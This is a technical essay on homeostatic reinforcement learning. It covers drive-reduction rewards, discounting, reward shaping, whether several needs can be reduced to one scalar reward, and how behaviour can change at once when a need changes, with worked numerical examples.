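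Several earlier models calculated reward by multiplying the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation. Keramati and Gutkin show that this approximates their own rule when outcomes are small, but the two differ when outcomes are large. Under their rule, an agent with gaps of 3 and 2 gets a reward of 4.2 from a meal of 1 unit, 5.8 from a meal of 3, 4.2 again from a meal of 5, and −6.6 from a meal of 7. In a multiplicative model, the meal of 7 would give seven times the reward of the meal of 1. Keramati and Gutkin propose testing this difference experimentally.

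### Why drive reduction keeps the needs near their setpoints

Rewarding an agent for reducing its drive might seem to give it a reason to go hungry first, so that it has more drive to reduce. Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem rules this out for an agent that discounts future rewards. Let D₀ be the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive after each later step. The discounted total of the rewards is

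(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. D₁ is subtracted in full and then added back with a weight of γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens to D₂ one step later, with everything multiplied by γ. The total is therefore

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase the total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the agent maximises its present drive minus a weighted average of its future drive.

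Suppose an agent starts at a drive of 10 and can reach zero by two routes, after which it stays there. On the first route, its drive falls to 4 and then to 0. On the second, it rises to 16 and then falls to 0. With γ = 0.9, the first route's rewards of 6 and 4 are worth 6 + 3.6 = 9.6, and the second route's rewards of −6 and 16 are worth −6 + 14.4 = 8.4. The formula gives the same answers, 10 − 0.1 × 4 and 10 − 0.1 × 16. Keramati and Gutkin accordingly predict that an animal offered two outcomes, one that reduces its drive and one that increases it, will take the drive-reducing one first.

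The algebra works for any function of the internal state, not only this drive formula. It also works when outcomes depend on chance, because it holds along every path the agent might take. A reviewer objected that the equivalence follows from how Keramati and Gutkin define reward, so it doesn't prove that reward-seeking and bodily stability coincide in real animals. That seems right, but the theorem is still a useful guarantee for a designer, who can adopt the definition. The guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not find.

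### Where the equivalence fails

Without discounting (γ = 1), the term that contains the later drives disappears, so the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. Both routes in the example then earn 10, even though one takes the agent through a much worse state.

Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with a hill walk in which height stands for drive. The walker's net descent depends only on where the walk starts and ends. They mistakenly write that, without discounting, the same is true of the summed height, which is greater if the walker crosses a peak. Similarly, an undiscounted agent has a higher total drive on the worse route, but its reward no longer reflects this.

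Keramati and Gutkin take the result as a reason for animals to discount the future. A reviewer found it more plausible that animals discount because the future is uncertain, and they dropped a claim that theirs was the only explanation. For artificial agents, the practical difficulty begins before γ reaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the two routes earn 9.96 and 9.84, a difference of 0.12 instead of 1.2. An agent would probably find the smaller difference harder to detect in noisy experience.

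The theorem also requires the reward to include every change in the drive, whatever caused it. The basic theory assumes that the internal state changes only through outcomes, but a real body uses energy all the time. Suppose a designer rewards the effect of each meal but doesn't subtract reward for the hunger that builds up in between. The agent can then get more reward by letting itself go hungry before it eats. With a steady company gap of 2, an agent that eats whenever its food gap reaches 3 receives 11.7 for two meals. If it waits until the gap reaches 6 and then eats both meals, it receives 32.2 for the same amount of food. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* avoids this by making the reward proportional to the change in drive at each step, so that increases in hunger count as well as decreases.

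*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* deals with the problem more fully by giving the agent a body that runs down even when it does nothing. In the original theory, an agent could reach its setpoint once and never need to act again. The original discount factor also counted actions, however long they took. The continuous version measures elapsed time, and the reward at each moment is the rate at which the drive is falling:

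r(t) = −dD/dt.

Integrating by parts gives the value of a policy as

V = D(now) + ln(γ) × J,

where J is the discounted total of future drive. Since ln(γ) is negative, maximising V again means minimising J. For γ = 0.9, ln(γ) is −0.105, close to the −0.1 in the step-by-step version.

Death causes a different problem. Keramati and Gutkin's proof assumes that every path finishes at the setpoint, where the drive is zero. If the agent's life or a training episode ends after T steps with a drive of D_T, the total reward becomes

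D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−1)D_T) − γ^T D_T.

The extra term at the end equals what the agent would lose if its drive stayed at D_T forever. Minimising drive and maximising drive reduction are then no longer the same. An agent that minimises its total drive up to the end can benefit from dying early, because drive after death isn't counted. An agent rewarded for drive reduction can't escape a high drive by dying, but it would still rather die at a drive of 1 than live on with an average drive of 3. Neither objective penalises death itself, so a designer who wants the agent to survive should add a penalty for dying.

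A reviewer raised the related objection that the theory unrealistically treats every route as open, including those from which an animal can't return. For example, an animal whose body temperature reaches 45°C can't cool down again and collect the reward. Keramati and Gutkin responded with a simulation of an agent that starts 30 units from its setpoint, with no prior knowledge, and moves its level up or down one unit at a time. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely, and each one is punished, which makes the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million trials, the agent never went further than 40 units from the setpoint.

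They also ran 100,000 such agents for 1,500 trials each, and the largest deviation from the setpoint was 61 units. If a deviation of 45 units had been fatal, the single agent would have survived, but at least one of the 100,000 would have died. The simulation shows that an agent tends to turn back when its body changes gradually. This tendency offers little protection against a single action with a large effect, such as drinking poison.

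### The link to reward shaping

Engineers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball. It may learn to touch the ball over and over again instead of trying to win. In 1999 Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of one particular form are safe:

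F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Adding F changes the total reward only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same.

If the potential is minus the drive, the bonus is D(s) − γD(s′). The drive-reduction reward can then be split into two parts:

D(s) − D(s′) = [D(s) − γD(s′)] − (1 − γ)D(s′).

The part in square brackets is a safe bonus. The rest is a penalty at every step, proportional to the agent's new drive. An agent rewarded for drive reduction therefore has the same best policy as one that is only penalised for being hungry or lonely, which is the equivalence theorem again. This split also gives another explanation for the failure at γ = 1, where the penalty vanishes and only the bonus remains.

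The bonus still affects learning. Under the penalty alone, with γ = 0.9, the meal that lowers the drive from 36.2 to 9.8 reduces the agent's loss from 3.6 points per step to 1.0. Under drive reduction, the same meal earns the agent 26.4 points at once. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that when an agent keeps a separate value estimate for each state, adding the bonus is equivalent to starting each estimate at Φ. In effect, the agent starts with lower value estimates for states with a higher drive.

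This may help explain a result from 2021. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues) compared definitions of homeostatic reward from earlier studies, using simulated bodies that had to learn low-level movements. The reward defined as the difference in drive performed best.

### Acting before there is a deficit

Animals often eat before they are short of energy, or start to shiver before they are cold. Hull's theory could not explain this, because an animal at its setpoint has no drive to reduce, and its action may even move it away from the setpoint.

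Keramati and Gutkin's main example is an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, who gave rats a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature, and the rats' temperature fell significantly on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. After four days of cues without ethanol, this response had weakened, and the next injection lowered their temperature more.

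In the simulated version, the agent sees the cue and can either start a warming response or do nothing. The ethanol arrives an hour later, whatever the agent does. The value of each choice is the discounted total of drive reduction over the next 24 hours. Warming up before the ethanol arrives increases the agent's drive at first, but it prevents a larger increase later, so the agent learns to do it.

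A simpler case in the 2011 paper shows how the calculation works. An animal at its normal temperature gets a warning that it will soon cool by l degrees. It can shiver now and raise its temperature by k degrees. One step later the cold arrives and leaves it l − k degrees below normal, and after another step it is back to normal. The total discounted reward is

V = −(1 − γ)[D(k) + γD(l − k)].

Suppose the expected drop is 2 degrees and γ = 0.9. With n = 4, m = 2 and no other needs, the drive is the square of the deviation. An animal that does nothing has a drive of 0 before the drop and 4 after it, so V is −0.36. One that warms up by 1 degree beforehand has a drive of 1 both before and after the drop, so V is −0.19. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when γ is close to 1, the best response is to warm up by half the expected drop. At exactly γ = 1, every response has a value of zero, so the animal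 has no reason to prepare.

This anticipation also depends on the shape of the drive. If m = n, the drive for a single need is just the size of the deviation. Warming up by 1 degree then replaces a later deviation of 2 degrees with two deviations of 1 degree, one of them earlier. This is slightly worse after discounting, so the animal does best to wait. Anticipation therefore requires more than learning and discounting. The drive must also penalise one large deviation more than two small ones, which for a single need requires n > m.

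A reviewer argued that the theory of incentive salience already explained such behaviour. In that theory, an animal learns the value of a cue in some reference state and then multiplies it by a factor for its current need. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the rat's temperature is still normal when it gets the cue, so the factor would not motivate it to warm up. Their agent responds to the cue because the value it has learned for warming up takes into account the later fall in temperature.

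Learned expectations should also produce mistakes when conditions change. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that got 1 gram of a substance per lever press during the first hour, and only 0.125 grams during the second. After the change, the agent waited its usual time before pressing because it still expected the large dose. It then needed a burst of presses to get back to its setpoint, and only later settled into a new, faster rhythm. A simple feedback system that acts whenever its level falls below the setpoint would change to the faster rhythm without this burst. Researchers could test this prediction in animals, as with the inverted U for large meals.

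Biologists often call preparation for future needs allostasis, or stability through change. Homeostasis, in the narrow sense, means correcting a deviation from a fixed setpoint after it happens. In the theory of allostasis that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, an expected demand moves the setpoint. A rat that expects ethanol would temporarily have a higher target temperature, so its normal temperature would count as too low and it would warm up. In their own theory, the setpoint stays fixed, and the rat accepts a small deviation now to avoid a larger one later.

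Both accounts predict that the rat's temperature will rise after the cue, so measuring it can't distinguish them. Keramati and Gutkin suggest looking at which actions the animal can learn. On their reading, allostasis allows only reflexes such as shivering, while their theory predicts that an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when warned of cold. Such learning would be evidence for learned anticipation, though a theory in which the setpoint moves could probably be extended to include learned actions.

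Yoshida and colleagues accept that a designer could add a moving setpoint to the framework, but point out that an agent with fixed setpoints can already look as if its setpoints move. Fever, for example, would not require a higher target temperature. If the extra heat helps the immune system recover, an agent with fixed targets for both temperature and immune signals might let its temperature rise for a while, because this lowers its total drive over the whole illness.

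## Can several needs always be reduced to one number?

Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula combines every need into one number before the agent learns from it. A designer could instead give the agent a vector reward, which is a list with a separate number for each need, such as 3 for food and 1 for company. A scalarisation is any rule that turns such a list into a single number. The drive formula is one, and the simplest is a weighted sum. Researchers disagree about whether a single number can always replace the list, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the state.

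### The "reward is enough" dispute

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that an agent could acquire perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities just by learning to maximise reward. In one of their examples, an agent gets a point for each round pebble it collects. This reward is simple, but because the world is complex, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, how to use tools and how to persuade people to help in order to collect more.

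They also expect one number to cover several goals, because it can represent a weighted combination of them. They think a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will solve the special cases too. An agent with two needs does have to choose between them, for example when the kitchen is to the left and its companions are to the right. If its choices are consistent, they imply some rate at which it trades food for company.

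Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that one number is enough for some abilities, such as imitation. They object that a weighted sum can't find every good compromise, and that an agent that observes only the total can't adapt quickly when its goals change. They also argue that methods that handle lists of rewards of any length are more general than single-reward methods, not less, because a single reward is a list of length one.

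Their biological evidence is less decisive. They write that the brain may convert different rewards into a common currency, but that the exchange rate changes as an animal becomes hungry or thirsty. This rules out fixed weights but still allows a single number that depends on hunger and thirst as well as on what the animal eats and drinks.

Vamplew and colleagues also grant that evolution, which selects for reproduction alone, has produced animals with many separate needs. An agent that maximises one number might likewise develop several needs. They reply that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure to do so, and that designers could build the needs in more easily.

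### Three places to live

Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of three places. Each day, the orchard supplies 10 units of food and no company, the town supplies 10 units of company and no food, and the farm supplies 4 units of each. The table shows each place's score under three rules.

| Place | Food | Company | Half of each, added | Sum of square roots | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
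| Orchard | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Town | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Farm | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The farm never has the highest weighted sum. If food has weight w and company has weight 1 − w, the orchard scores 10w, the town scores 10(1 − w) and the farm scores 4. The orchard's and town's scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is higher than the farm's 4.

Yet the farm is a reasonable choice, since nowhere else offers more food without less company, or more company without less food. The farm is therefore on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one need while at least matching on the rest. The orchard and the town are on it too. On a graph of food against company, a straight line from the orchard to the town passes through (5, 5), and the farm lies below it. An option below that line can't have the highest weighted sum, whatever the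 weights. If the farm supplied 6 of each, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any food weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

The square root ranks the farm first because it is concave, meaning it has diminishing returns. The first 4 units of food add 2 to the score, and the next 6 add only 1.2. The minimum goes further and depends only on the worst-supplied need. The drive formula also ranks the farm first. If we treat each place's supplies as need levels, with setpoints of 10, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is 51 at the farm and 100 at either of the other places.

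Some preferences are harder to reduce to one number. Suppose food always comes first, and company only breaks ties. If both come in whole units from 0 to 10, the score 11 × food + company gives exactly this order. If both can take any value on a continuous scale, no score works, because each amount of food would require its own separate stretch of the number line, and the line can't fit that many. Vamplew and colleagues cite such orderings as an argument against scalar reward. The objection matters little for an agent whose gauges have limited precision.

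### Average outcomes and single lives

The agent could also toss a coin to choose between the orchard and the town. On average it would get 5 units of food and 5 of company, more of each than at the farm. Under the minimum rule, this average outcome scores 5 and the farm scores 4, so the coin toss ranks higher. But every agent that tosses the coin ends up with either no food or no company. If the designer scores each possible outcome before averaging, the coin toss scores 0 and the farm ranks higher. The square-root rule also ranks the coin toss above the farm when the designer averages first (4.5) and below it when the designer scores first (3.2).

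Scoring each life separately makes more sense for an agent with needs, because food in one life can't feed the agent in another. Scoring the average outcome can suit a fleet of delivery robots if the owner cares only about the fleet's total deliveries and energy use.

The same problem comes up within a single life. An agent may average 10 units of food a day by feasting for a week and starving for a month. Homeostatic rewards avoid this by scoring the need levels at every step instead of scoring the total food eaten.

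### Soft maximin

Choosing the option with the best minimum is called maximin. It protects the worst-supplied need, but it can also paralyse an agent. If the agent has dozens of objectives, almost anything it does will set one of them back slightly, so doing nothing usually wins. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, looked for rules between maximin and a plain sum. Their most successful rule transforms the value x of an action for each need, where doing nothing counts as zero, and then adds the results:

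f(x) = ln(1 + x) for gains, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for losses.

Gaining 10 in food adds 2.4 and losing 1 in company subtracts 1.7, so the agent accepts the exchange. If it would lose 2 in company instead, that subtracts 6.4, so it refuses. An agent using maximin would refuse both exchanges. For the three places to live, the rule gives the farm 3.2 and the others 2.4.

A concave rule does not always score the farm higher. Another of their rules, f(x) = x + 1 − e^(−x), penalizes losses heavily but is almost linear for large gains, so it gives the orchard 11 and the farm just under 10. A further rule, close to homeostasis, adds up task performance in the ordinary way and subtracts the square of any deviation from a safety target, which can be a setpoint such as a comfortable temperature.

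Smith and colleagues tested the rules in four grid worlds, with one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding damage. In one of these worlds, an agent carrying two bottles may drop one on the way, and it loses 50 points for each bottle it leaves behind. The logarithmic rule learned faster than the best earlier method, which counts the task reward only after the safety reward reaches a threshold. This result is encouraging, but the worlds are tiny and have only two objectives.

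These rules are sensitive to units. Losing one hour of company subtracts 1.7, but if the designer records the same loss as ten tenths of an hour, it subtracts about 22,000. A weighted sum is also sensitive to units, but a tenfold change in the unit changes the amount subtracted only tenfold.

The result also depends on where the designer applies the rule. Smith and colleagues applied it to the agent's value estimates, which are already averages over what might happen. An agent would estimate the coin toss at 5 for food and 5 for company, score it at 3.6, and prefer it to the farm. Applying the rule to the reward at each step makes the agent more cautious, because a loss of 2 followed by a gain of 2 then scores −5.3 instead of 0. According to a reply in a discussion of *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, this caution slows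 learning.

### What a single reward cannot express

Several theorems set limits on what one reward can express. They mostly concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest state and action.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways for a designer to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events. They assumed a finite environment, a fixed discount factor, and policies and rewards without randomness. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction is acceptable.

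An example with two needs shows why one number isn't always enough. An agent alternates between two rooms and can either eat or talk in each. The designer wants it to eat in one room and talk in the other, but doesn't mind which is which. Let the rewards be a for eating and b for talking in the first room, and c and d for the same actions in the second. The acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, while the unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the two acceptable policies can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both rewards in a room by the same factor.

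These failures appeared under nearly all the conditions Abel and colleagues tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that some of the sets had no matching reward. They also gave an efficient method that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it requires full knowledge of the environment. Even if a task can be expressed as a reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

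Suppose a designer ranks all policies by their average discounted total for each need. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a single Markov reward can give the same ranking only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. No single Markov reward can therefore reproduce the rankings given by maximin, "food first", or "maximise company once food reaches 5", except in trivial cases such as when one need is always the worse supplied.

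This theorem assumes that the states, actions and discount factor are fixed, and that the reward must match the whole ranking of policies. If the designer only needs one particular policy to be best, some Markov reward will always achieve that, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training seldom finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too.

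Their other main theorem is about scoring single lives. If two Markov rewards rank every possible infinite life in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then each life's total under one reward is a fixed multiple of its total under the other, plus a constant. A designer therefore can't find a new Markov reward whose total is the logarithm or square root of the old total. An agent that pursues such a score has to know how much reward it has already collected to decide whether a gamble is worth taking.

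### What preferences must be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked the question the other way round: what must a designer's preferences be like for a Markov reward to express them? Their answer is five axioms, applied to preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. The first four are the standard ones for rational choice under uncertainty:

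- Completeness: the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

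The fifth concerns time. Adding the same experience t to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on what follows. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r for which

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where u(h) is the value of history h. This result allows the discount factor to vary with the experience, which the other theorems mostly don't.

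Limits on averages break the independence axiom. Suppose a designer wants average food of at least 4 and, subject to that, as much company as possible. Option A gives 5 food and 2 company, and option B gives 3 food and 8 company, so A is better because B breaks the limit. If the designer mixes each option half and half with a third that gives 9 food and no company, the mixture with A averages 7 food and 1 company, and the mixture with B averages 6 food and 4 company. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with B is better because it gives more company. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals fall outside their definition of a rational purpose. A designer may reasonably prefer to keep the goal and give up the axiom.

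Completeness can also be disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't represent goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. A care robot's designer may have no view on how much privacy an hour of company is worth, but a single reward commits the robot to some exchange rate between the two.

### Needs with different discount rates

Vamplew and colleagues mention that pain demands an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and conclude that one signal can't combine them. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives a precise version of the difficulty. His agent can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

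| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and puts work off again, so it ends up with the worst plan.

Pitis proves that if objectives may have different discount factors, no method of combining them can meet all of the following conditions. The separate and combined preferences must satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and must rank tomorrow's actions the same way today as they will tomorrow. If two options are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combined preference. The method must also work for any set of objectives and give each one some influence. The result holds whenever there are at least three policies that are not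 mixtures of one another. If the discount factors are equal, a weighted sum meets all the conditions.

Pitis's remedy is to have the agent store one extra number, a weight, for each objective. After each day, the agent multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor, so on the second day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Another day of play now gains 0.25 but loses 0.27 by delaying work, so the agent starts work as planned. The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis suggests letting them fade gradually.

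A homeostatic agent can treat pain as more urgent than hunger while using one discount factor for the whole drive. The designer can make the drive rise more steeply with pain than with hunger and let the agent's food level fall slowly. Pitis's theorem applies only if the designer wants the agent to care less about one need's future than another's.

### Making the need levels part of the state

All these difficulties depend on what the state contains. The agent with two rooms can satisfy its designer if its state includes what it did in the last room. It then gets a Markov reward for doing something different.

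A homeostatic agent's state must likewise include its need levels. If the state records only the outside world, the agent's preferences break the fifth axiom. For example, a hungry and slightly lonely agent prefers a meal to a conversation, but after eating it prefers the conversation. Adding a meal to the start of both histories reverses the preference, which no discount factor between 0 and 1 can do. If the state includes the food level, a meal at level 4 and a meal at level 7 are different experiences, and each can have its own reward. Drive reduction depends only on the need levels before and after a step, so it is then a scalar reward that the agent can learn from by ordinary methods.

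The same method works for the sum of square roots. The designer adds running totals of food and company to the state, and rewards the agent with each increase in the score. An agent that has had 4 units of food and 1 of company gets 0.24 for another unit of food or 0.41 for another unit of company. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score.

Skalse and Abate recognise this workaround in tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state, so the whole past can be inferred from the state. They object that the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and that the resulting reward would not carry over to another one. This objection is fair for rewards built by hand for each state, but much weaker for need levels, because the designer can compute them with the same formula in any environment.

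If a designer applies the minimum to the average outcome, no single reward can express the designer's ranking, even if the agent's state includes more of its history. This designer ranks a fair coin toss between the orchard and the town above both of them. Under any single reward, the toss is worth the average of the two policies' values, so it can't be worth more than both. One number is therefore enough for the needs of an agent with a single life, provided that the designer can say how the needs trade off, but it isn't enough for every goal a designer might have for a whole population of agents.

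### The slot-machine argument

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, argues that a changing reward and a changing environment are the same problem. In one example, an agent plays three slot machines whose odds change from time to time without warning. After each change, it plays badly until it has learned the new odds. In another version, the machines stay the same and give food, friendship and rest with different odds, but changes in the agent's body alter what it needs from time to time. Because the agent can't sense its needs, it also plays badly after each of these changes until it has learned which machines are now rewarding.

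Suppose food is worth 5 points to the agent and friendship is worth 1. One machine gives food half the time and another gives friendship half the time, so they yield 2.5 and 0.5 points on average. If the agent becomes full and lonely and the two values swap, the averages swap too. An agent that sees only its points can't tell this from a change in the machines. A light showing the current odds would help when the machines change, just as interoception helps when the agent's needs change.

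The argument covers what the agent needs to know to choose well, but not how fast it adapts. An agent that sees whether each machine gives food or friendship can still use that knowledge when its needs change, while one that recorded only points has to relearn which machines to choose.

### What a vector keeps

A commenter on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's essay asked whether their method was just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. If V is the list of values and S is the rule that combines them, the agent maximises S(V). The commenter still saw advantages in keeping the list, because people can inspect it and can change S while the agent is running. Smith and colleagues replied that their agents combine the values only when choosing an action, so the agents learn about each objective separately.

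Suppose the farm supplies 6 units of each need, and the agent has learned the values of all three places with equal weights. If it stored only the totals, it has 5 for the orchard, 5 for the town and 6 for the farm. When the designer raises the weight of food to 0.8, it can't calculate the new totals from these. An agent that stored the separate values for each need can immediately calculate the new totals as 8, 2 and 6, and move to the orchard. It can do this only for policies it has already evaluated, and the best policy for some new weights may be one it has never tried.

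The list also shows why the agent chose as it did, whereas a total of 5 could mean plenty of food and no company, or the reverse. Vamplew and colleagues describe an automated factory in which a parrot gets loose. A system with separate values for animal safety, human safety, product damage and output could detect that it has never had to trade animal safety against the other three, and shut down or ask a person. If the system had learned only a single total, the parrot might change that total without any indication of which objective was at stake.

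## How can behaviour change at once when a need changes?

An agent that has stored only one total value for each situation has to relearn those values when its needs change. Rats can adjust without relearning, at least when the need is for salt. Rats that had learned to avoid a lever approached it the first time they saw it while short of salt, a condition they had never been in before. Several mechanisms could produce this change, and they differ in what the animal or agent must have learned in advance.

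### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three levers. When the first lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a tube squirted a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled a squirt of sugar solution, and the third signalled nothing. The rats could neither earn the squirts nor avoid them. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

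Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together mimic the brain signals of salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. None had yet tasted salt while deficient. They treated the sugar lever as before and continued to ignore the third.

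When the squirts resumed later that day, the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoying the salt as on any earlier day. After five days with free access to salt, they were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test.

The experiment was small, and Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive. But other experiments support the same conclusion. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes salt-deficient rats that drank a sour or bitter liquid that had earlier been mixed with salt, even though it no longer contained any and they had never tasted salt while deficient.

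An ordinary reinforcement learner would not behave like this. Suppose a squirt is worth −1 to a rat with enough salt and +1 to a deficient one. After training, the learner has stored a value of −1 for the lever. The injection changes what salt is worth but not the stored value. If each new taste moves that value a tenth of the way towards +1, the lever becomes attractive only after the seventh taste.

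A drive-reduction reward doesn't solve this problem. The effective weight of salt changes as soon as the salt level falls, so the first taste would earn a positive reward. But the rats approached the lever before they had tasted anything.

A general increase in motivation doesn't explain the change either. Robinson and Berridge describe it with a formula that adds log κ to the learned value, where κ is 1 in the rat's usual state and grows with its appetite for salt. With natural logarithms, any κ above about 2.7 makes a lever worth −1 attractive. If the same κ applied to the third lever, whose learned value is 0, that lever would become attractive too. So κ has to act only on cues for salt, which means the rat must have learned which lever goes with salt, and not just that this lever is bad.

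### Need levels as inputs

One option is to include the agent's need levels in its state, as is usual for homeostatic agents. In most of the work that Yoshida and colleagues review, agents learn by trial and error what to do in each combination of need levels and surroundings. An agent that has often been hungry and often been full can then switch its behaviour at once when it goes from one to the other.

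Its response to a new deficit depends on how it generalises. Suppose the drive is the square of the deviation from the setpoint and a squirt adds 4 units of salt. At a shortage of x units, the squirt earns

x² − (x − 4)² = 8x − 16.

This gives a reward of −16 at the setpoint, −8 when the agent is one unit short and −24 when it is one unit over. If the agent has experienced only those three levels and keeps a separate value for each, it has no value for a shortage of 6. If it instead fits a straight line through the three rewards, it correctly predicts a reward of 32 for that shortage. A neural network might do either, depending on its design and training.

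Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, object that this method needs more training, because the agent has to discover how each need affects value. It also has many more situations to learn about. With 36 places and 11 possible levels each for food and company, a table covering every combination needs 4,356 values, whereas one value per place for each need takes only 72. Millidge and colleagues also point out that instant adjustment to a new deficit isn't guaranteed. The straight-line example shows that such adjustment is possible, though, so the salt experiment rules out only versions of the method that generalise badly.

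### Predicting the outcome

A planning agent learns which events follow which, and uses this to predict the consequences of its choices. In the salt experiment, it would predict that salt follows the lever, then calculate what salt is worth at its current salt level. At a shortage of 6 units, the drive formula gives a value of 32, so the lever becomes attractive immediately.

The second step is harder for a rat, which has no formula to apply. A rat that judged salt by remembering earlier tastes would avoid it, because all of them were unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rat must instead use the taste it expects and the current state of its body to calculate a value it has never experienced. They call this "model-based", though they acknowledge that nobody has yet proposed a complete algorithm for it.

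Yoshida and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which an artificial agent is given knowledge of how its own body works and what it prefers, but has to learn where resources are and how the world behaves. Planning then requires a lot of computation mainly when the rewards are far away. With three possible actions at each step, looking ahead ten steps means considering up to 59,049 sequences.

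Byrnes proposes a mechanism simpler than a full plan, in which the brain has perhaps hundreds of small learned predictors, each for one bodily event, such as tasting salt or getting goose bumps. Their predictions go to the brainstem, where they can affect the reward. When the lever appears, the salt predictor signals that salt is coming. If the rat is short of salt, an innate circuit can respond to that signal by rewarding the rat for turning towards the lever.

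This also explains how an animal can respond immediately to a deficit it has never felt, but only if it already has a suitable predictor and an innate circuit that uses that predictor. Without such a circuit, the animal would have to learn from experience what relieves the deficit. Byrnes's account also includes need levels as inputs, so a brain could use both methods.

### Reward bases

Millidge and colleagues apply the idea of storing a separate value for each need to the brain, and call the separate rewards reward bases. Let r₁(x) be the food the agent gets in situation x and r₂(x) the company. If m₁ and m₂ are the current weights of the two needs, the total reward is

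r(x) = m₁r₁(x) + m₂r₂(x).

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy that takes it through situations x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Its value at x₀ is the average discounted total, where E stands for the average over everything that might happen:

V(x₀) = E[r(x₀) + γr(x₁) + γ²r(x₂) + …].

Substituting the formula for r and collecting the food terms and the company terms gives

V(x₀) = m₁E[r₁(x₀) + γr₁(x₁) + …] + m₂E[r₂(x₀) + γr₂(x₁) + …].

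The first average is V₁, the value of the policy if only food counted, and the second is V₂, its value if only company counted. Therefore

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂.

For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their values. The agent can learn each reward's value, V₁ and V₂, by the ordinary method, with a separate prediction error for each, and calculate a new V as soon as the weights change.

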